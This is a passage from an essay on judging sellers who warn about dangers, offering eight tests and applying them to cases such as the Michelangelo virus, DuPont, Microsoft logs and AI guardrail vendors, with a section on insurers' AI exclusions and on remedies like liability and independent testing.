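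Brito and Watkins accepted the evidence about Stuxnet, a computer worm that sabotaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, because researchers had taken its code apart and anyone could examine it. Still, they called it one data point, which proved that such a weapon was possible but not that anyone was likely to use one to black out a country. They also warned against treating evidence of one threat as evidence of another. Spying on a company doesn't prove that the spies can cut off its electricity. Similarly, cheap AI-assisted break-ins don't prove that AI could cause human extinction.

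Princeton CITP's *Don't love the cyber bomb, but don't ignore it either* replies that thousands of attempted intrusions a day are a sign of a dangerous environment. It argues that hard numbers are scarce even for real threats, and that nobody demands an accurate count of foreign spies before funding the CIA. It agrees that defence contractors rushed into cybersecurity for the money, but says researchers were discussing the problems long before then.

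That last point is the strongest, because readers can check it against the dates of old papers and talks. The comparison with spies is weaker, because the public would have to trust experts who have seen secret evidence and who may work for the agency that wants the budget. Officials can gain from fear as much as companies do. Brito and Watkins describe communities in 18 American states competing to host the military's new Cyber Command, some with offers of land and tax breaks.

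### Eight tests

Both literatures suggest facts to look up about a seller, though neither offers a way to condemn one on motive alone. The eight tests below cover control, size, effectiveness and gain.

1. Does the seller control the danger? Incident reports may trace the harm to a particular product, and technical documentation lists its default settings.
2. Do people without a stake confirm it? Useful records include reports by government agencies, accident statistics and the notes that software maintainers publish with repairs. Whoever wrote them should also disclose their funding.
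3. Does the forecast have a date, and could it fail? The record to find is the original statement, since later summaries often drop the range or the conditions.
4. Have outsiders measured the remedy? A good test report counts false alarms as well as successes and compares the product with cheaper precautions.
5. What does the seller lose if the danger disappears? Annual accounts and share filings often show how much revenue comes from protection.
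6. Is there a free or built-in remedy? Price lists show what each licence includes, and governments and competitors sometimes give tools away.
7. Who pays when the seller is wrong? The contract should contain any warranty or refund, and any cap on damages.
8. Has the seller acted on the warning at a cost? Examples are a product held back, a contract refused or an expensive change to the seller's own systems, preferably with confirmation from somebody else.

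The criteria differ in weight, so counting how many a market passes would be a mistake. Proof that a seller secretly caused the harm outweighs seven good answers. A seller's dependence on the harm continuing is weaker evidence, since every honest maker of fire extinguishers would lose its business if fires stopped.

### What insurers reveal

Unlike most sellers of protection, insurers lose money when they misjudge the danger. If they charge too little, claims exceed premiums, and if they charge too much, a competitor can take their customers. Their decisions about AI should therefore be some evidence of how dangerous it is.

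Many American insurers have been preparing to stop covering AI risks. In 2025 the insurer Berkley introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies that cover company directors, professional mistakes and the management of other people's money. According to the law firm Fenwick, the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard policies for the industry, introduced an exclusion for generative AI in general liability insurance in January 2026. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes three versions. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation.

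*The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions were in force by August. No product from a state-licensed ("admitted") insurer replaced the lost cover. The count doesn't show what share of businesses lost cover. In September, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported that most insurers' policies still didn't mention AI, which leaves insurers and policyholders free to argue about a claim.

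Other insurers did the opposite. CFC added explicit AI cover to its intellectual property policy in September (McGee, 2026, *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage*). In November, Cowbell announced a separate policy for American businesses whose AI agents act on their behalf (Insurance Journal, 2026, *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs*). *Does AI need its own insurance market?* (Snape, 2026) found that such policies were gaining ground, although much of the risk still fell under several older kinds of insurance.

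An insurer may exclude a risk because it can't work out what to charge, so the exclusions alone don't show that AI is very dangerous. If the yearly chance of a $1 million claim could be anywhere from 0.1% to 5%, the fair premium before expenses is between $1,000 and $50,000. An insurer that charges $10,000 will lose customers if the true chance is 0.1%, and will lose an average of $40,000 per policy if it is 5%.

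Insurers also worry about claims that arrive together. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim in a year. It should expect to pay about $10 million a year, and if the claims are independent, it will rarely pay more than twice that. But if all 1,000 companies use the same AI model and one fault would hit them all, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. The average is the same, but a $1 billion payout could bankrupt the insurer.

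Joe Lam of Verisk, ISO's parent company, helped write the new exclusions. He told Insurance Journal that new wording always attracts interest, and that insurers who can't exclude a risk might refuse to insure the customer at all. Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* contrasts American insurers' focus on exclusions with some British insurers' move to explicit cover. British and American companies use much the same models, so the difference is probably partly due to courts and business strategy as well as the technology.

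The lawsuits that worry insurers are mostly ordinary ones. A study by the insurance broker Gallagher found that AI-related lawsuits rose by 978% from 2021 to 2025. According to Alana McMullin, a lawyer who defends clients in insurance disputes, most have concerned intellectual property, privacy, discrimination, consumer protection or claims by investors. An insurer could exclude AI from coverage because of these cases without having any view on whether AI might escape human control. Insurance also can't reveal much about the risk of extinction, because no one would survive to make a claim.

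Insurers can also create a gap in cover and then sell a policy that fills it. Fenwick compares AI with cyberattacks, which older policies covered by default until insurers excluded them and introduced separate cyber policies. McMullin expects some insurers to cover AI risks, probably for an additional premium. For a customer who used to have that cover, this looks similar to paying extra for Microsoft's logs. But with a separate policy, a bakery that doesn't use AI doesn't have to share the cost of claims against companies that do.

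The exclusions have attracted other sellers too. Erin Kenneally, whose company DLTASKOP aims to give insurers the evidence to price AI risk, says insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding it, and that many companies have lost cover without noticing. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) also reports Kenneally's figure that standard security controls didn't help in 92% of AI incidents. Kenneally stands to gain from this warning, but any company can check the claim about lost cover by reading its own policy. The 92% figure is harder to judge because it depends on which incidents were counted.

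Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) describes Harbor, a start-up that plans to monitor a company's AI agents, block their mistakes and cover the remaining risk with its own money. A vendor that pays when its monitor fails has a strong reason to find out how well the monitor works. But the promise only protects customers if the vendor has enough money to pay them. Harbor had just raised $10 million. If 20 customers each had covered losses of $1 million, it would owe twice that amount, unless another insurer shared the cost.

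Insurance discounts may be better evidence. If insurers charged companies with a particular guardrail 20% less because those companies had made fewer claims, buyers would have good reason to think the guardrail worked. But Cowbell's policy, for one, is too new to have a useful claims history.

### The tests applied

The table applies the tests to six cases. The Microsoft case covers only the security logs, and the guardrails case covers only vendors that don't make the underlying AI model.

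| Test | ProTraf | Michelangelo | Microsoft | DuPont | Project Glasswing | AI guardrails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seller controls the danger | Yes, until others had the code | No | Partly: its own flaws, not the hackers | Largely, as the biggest CFC maker | Partly: its own model, not rivals' | No |
| People without a stake confirm it | Yes | The virus, but not the five million | Yes | Yes | Many flaws, but not the "thousands" | Yes |
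| Forecast has a date and could fail | No known forecast | Yes, 6 March 1992 | Not needed after real breaches | Could fail, but no date | Rivals to catch up soon, no date | Usually a demonstration instead |
| Outsiders have measured the remedy | No known test | Only a test McAfee paid for | One real detection | Yes | Repairs, but not attacks prevented | Yes, with poor results |
| Seller's loss if the danger disappears | Its business | A surge in sales | Some security revenue | Sales of dearer substitutes | One selling point among several | Its business |
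| Free or built-in remedy | The founders could stop | Yes | For many logs, after 2023 | No | Software users get repairs free | Partly: free filters, fewer permissions |
| Who pays when the seller is wrong | Victims | Buyers | Mostly customers | The public | Maintainers, who sort out false reports | Usually the customer |
| Seller acted at a cost | No | Only by McAfee's account | Gave up log fees, under pressure | Stopped making CFCs, with substitutes to sell | Held back general sale, cost unknown | Hardly applies |

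The ProTraf column depends on hindsight. At the time, only an investigator could have filled in the control cell, which mattered most.

With the Michelangelo virus, asking somebody without a product to sell could have made matters worse, since Klaus Brunnstein, who gave away a removal tool, had a higher estimate than McAfee. The free tools were more useful to an ordinary PC owner than any estimate, because a check that costs nothing and takes seconds is worth doing whether five million machines have the virus or 50,000. The estimate mattered more to a company deciding whether to buy software for every office.

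DuPont did poorly at warning about its own product, but the outside evidence for its substitutes is among the best in the table. Its decision to stop making CFCs is hard to count as a sacrifice, because a ban would help it sell something more expensive. Microsoft gave up revenue from its logs, but it was under government pressure, so it is hard to tell what it would have done on its own.

Two important figures are missing for Glasswing. One is the number of attacks the repairs prevented. If criminals later used one of the repaired Firefox flaws against people who hadn't updated, that would be evidence that the repair had protected those who had. The other is the revenue Anthropic gave up by restricting Mythos, which Anthropic could publish and an auditor could check.

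The cost test hardly applies to an independent guardrail vendor because the vendor has no dangerous product to withdraw. A buyer shouldn't count that against the vendor, which can still accept liability or pay for a guardrail test that attackers design.

### How the tests can mislead

Several experts who confirm a danger may all have heard about it from the same person. In September 2002 *The New York Times* reported, relying on anonymous officials, that Iraq had sought aluminium tubes for enriching uranium. Vice President Dick Cheney cited the story on television the same day. Brito and Watkins point out that the administration was citing its own leak. Technical experts at the Department of Energy had concluded that the tubes weren't suitable for enrichment.

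Experts' warnings can count for much less when they share a source. If a listener thinks a danger is 20% likely and hears three independent warnings that each double the odds, the odds rise from 1:4 to 8:4, or about 67%. If all three experts are repeating one official, the odds should double only once, to about 33%. The cryptographers who assessed Anthropic's lattice papers also got them from Anthropic, but they could check the mathematics themselves, so their assessments added much more than repeating Anthropic's claims would have.

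Rare disasters leave little to measure. If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, there is a 90% chance of ten years without one. Even with a 20% chance each year, ten years without one would happen about one time in nine. Requiring past cases would therefore dismiss some serious dangers. Princeton CITP suggests looking at accidents, because an adversary may be able to cause deliberately what has already happened by chance. The 2003 blackout in the northeastern United States, which wasn't a cyberattack, showed how far a failure could spread, though not how easily an attacker could start one.

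An honest seller can do badly on several tests. Phelps took money from companies that profited from more diagnoses, and supported the work with letters from grateful readers. A new security company may not be able to afford an outside evaluation or a large guarantee, even if its product is good. In such cases the buyer knows that the claims are unproven, which is a reason to ask for a trial before signing a long contract. A large company can pass more easily, because it can pay for a flattering audit and make a sacrifice it will hardly notice.

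### Matching the remedy to the danger

Prosecution suits cases where a seller fabricated a danger, because investigators can seize messages and question employees, which customers can't do. Prosecution would be a poor response to a seller who overstated a real danger in good faith. The threat of prison would also discourage people from giving warnings that might turn out to be wrong.

Exaggerated dangers call for disclosure of the evidence behind them. A seller who publishes the range of an estimate and the number of people surveyed lets others correct it. Brito and Watkins wanted the government to declassify evidence about cyber threats, and Princeton CITP agreed that there was too much secrecy. But publishing the details of a weakness in encryption could help attackers before anyone repairs it. Governments could instead let independent specialists examine the evidence in private and publish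 their judgement of how large the danger is.

When a company's own product creates the danger, the main remedies are liability and built-in safety. Dourado (2012) cautions in *Is There a Cybersecurity Market Failure?* that harm to outsiders doesn't by itself justify regulation, because the people involved can sometimes strike a bargain. Economists once used beekeepers and apple farmers as a standard example of market failure, because each was thought to benefit the other without being paid. Then an economist talked to both groups and found that farmers routinely paid for pollination.

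Dourado argues that whoever can prevent a harm most cheaply should do so. If an AI developer can build in a safeguard for $1 million, and 10,000 customers would otherwise spend $500 each, having the developer do it saves $4 million in total. If the safeguard depends on details of each customer's business, the customers may be able to provide it more cheaply. A bank and its AI supplier can agree in a contract who will provide the safeguard. But the victim of a voice-cloning phone call had no chance to bargain with the company that made the software, which makes the case for liability or compulsory safeguards much stronger.

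The effectiveness of liability also depends on whether the company can pay. A start-up with $2 million and no insurance can't fully compensate victims who lose $50 million, and it has at most $2 million to lose in a lawsuit. Insurance exclusions for AI make victims less likely to be compensated, though a company without insurance may also take more care because its own money is at risk.

Independent testing is the main remedy for outside dangers, and buyers also need it for the other forms. A vendor that pays for a test shouldn't also choose the competing products, as McAfee did in 1992. A group of buyers could share the cost and choose the products, or a public body could do both, much as the UK AI Security Institute tests models at public expense.
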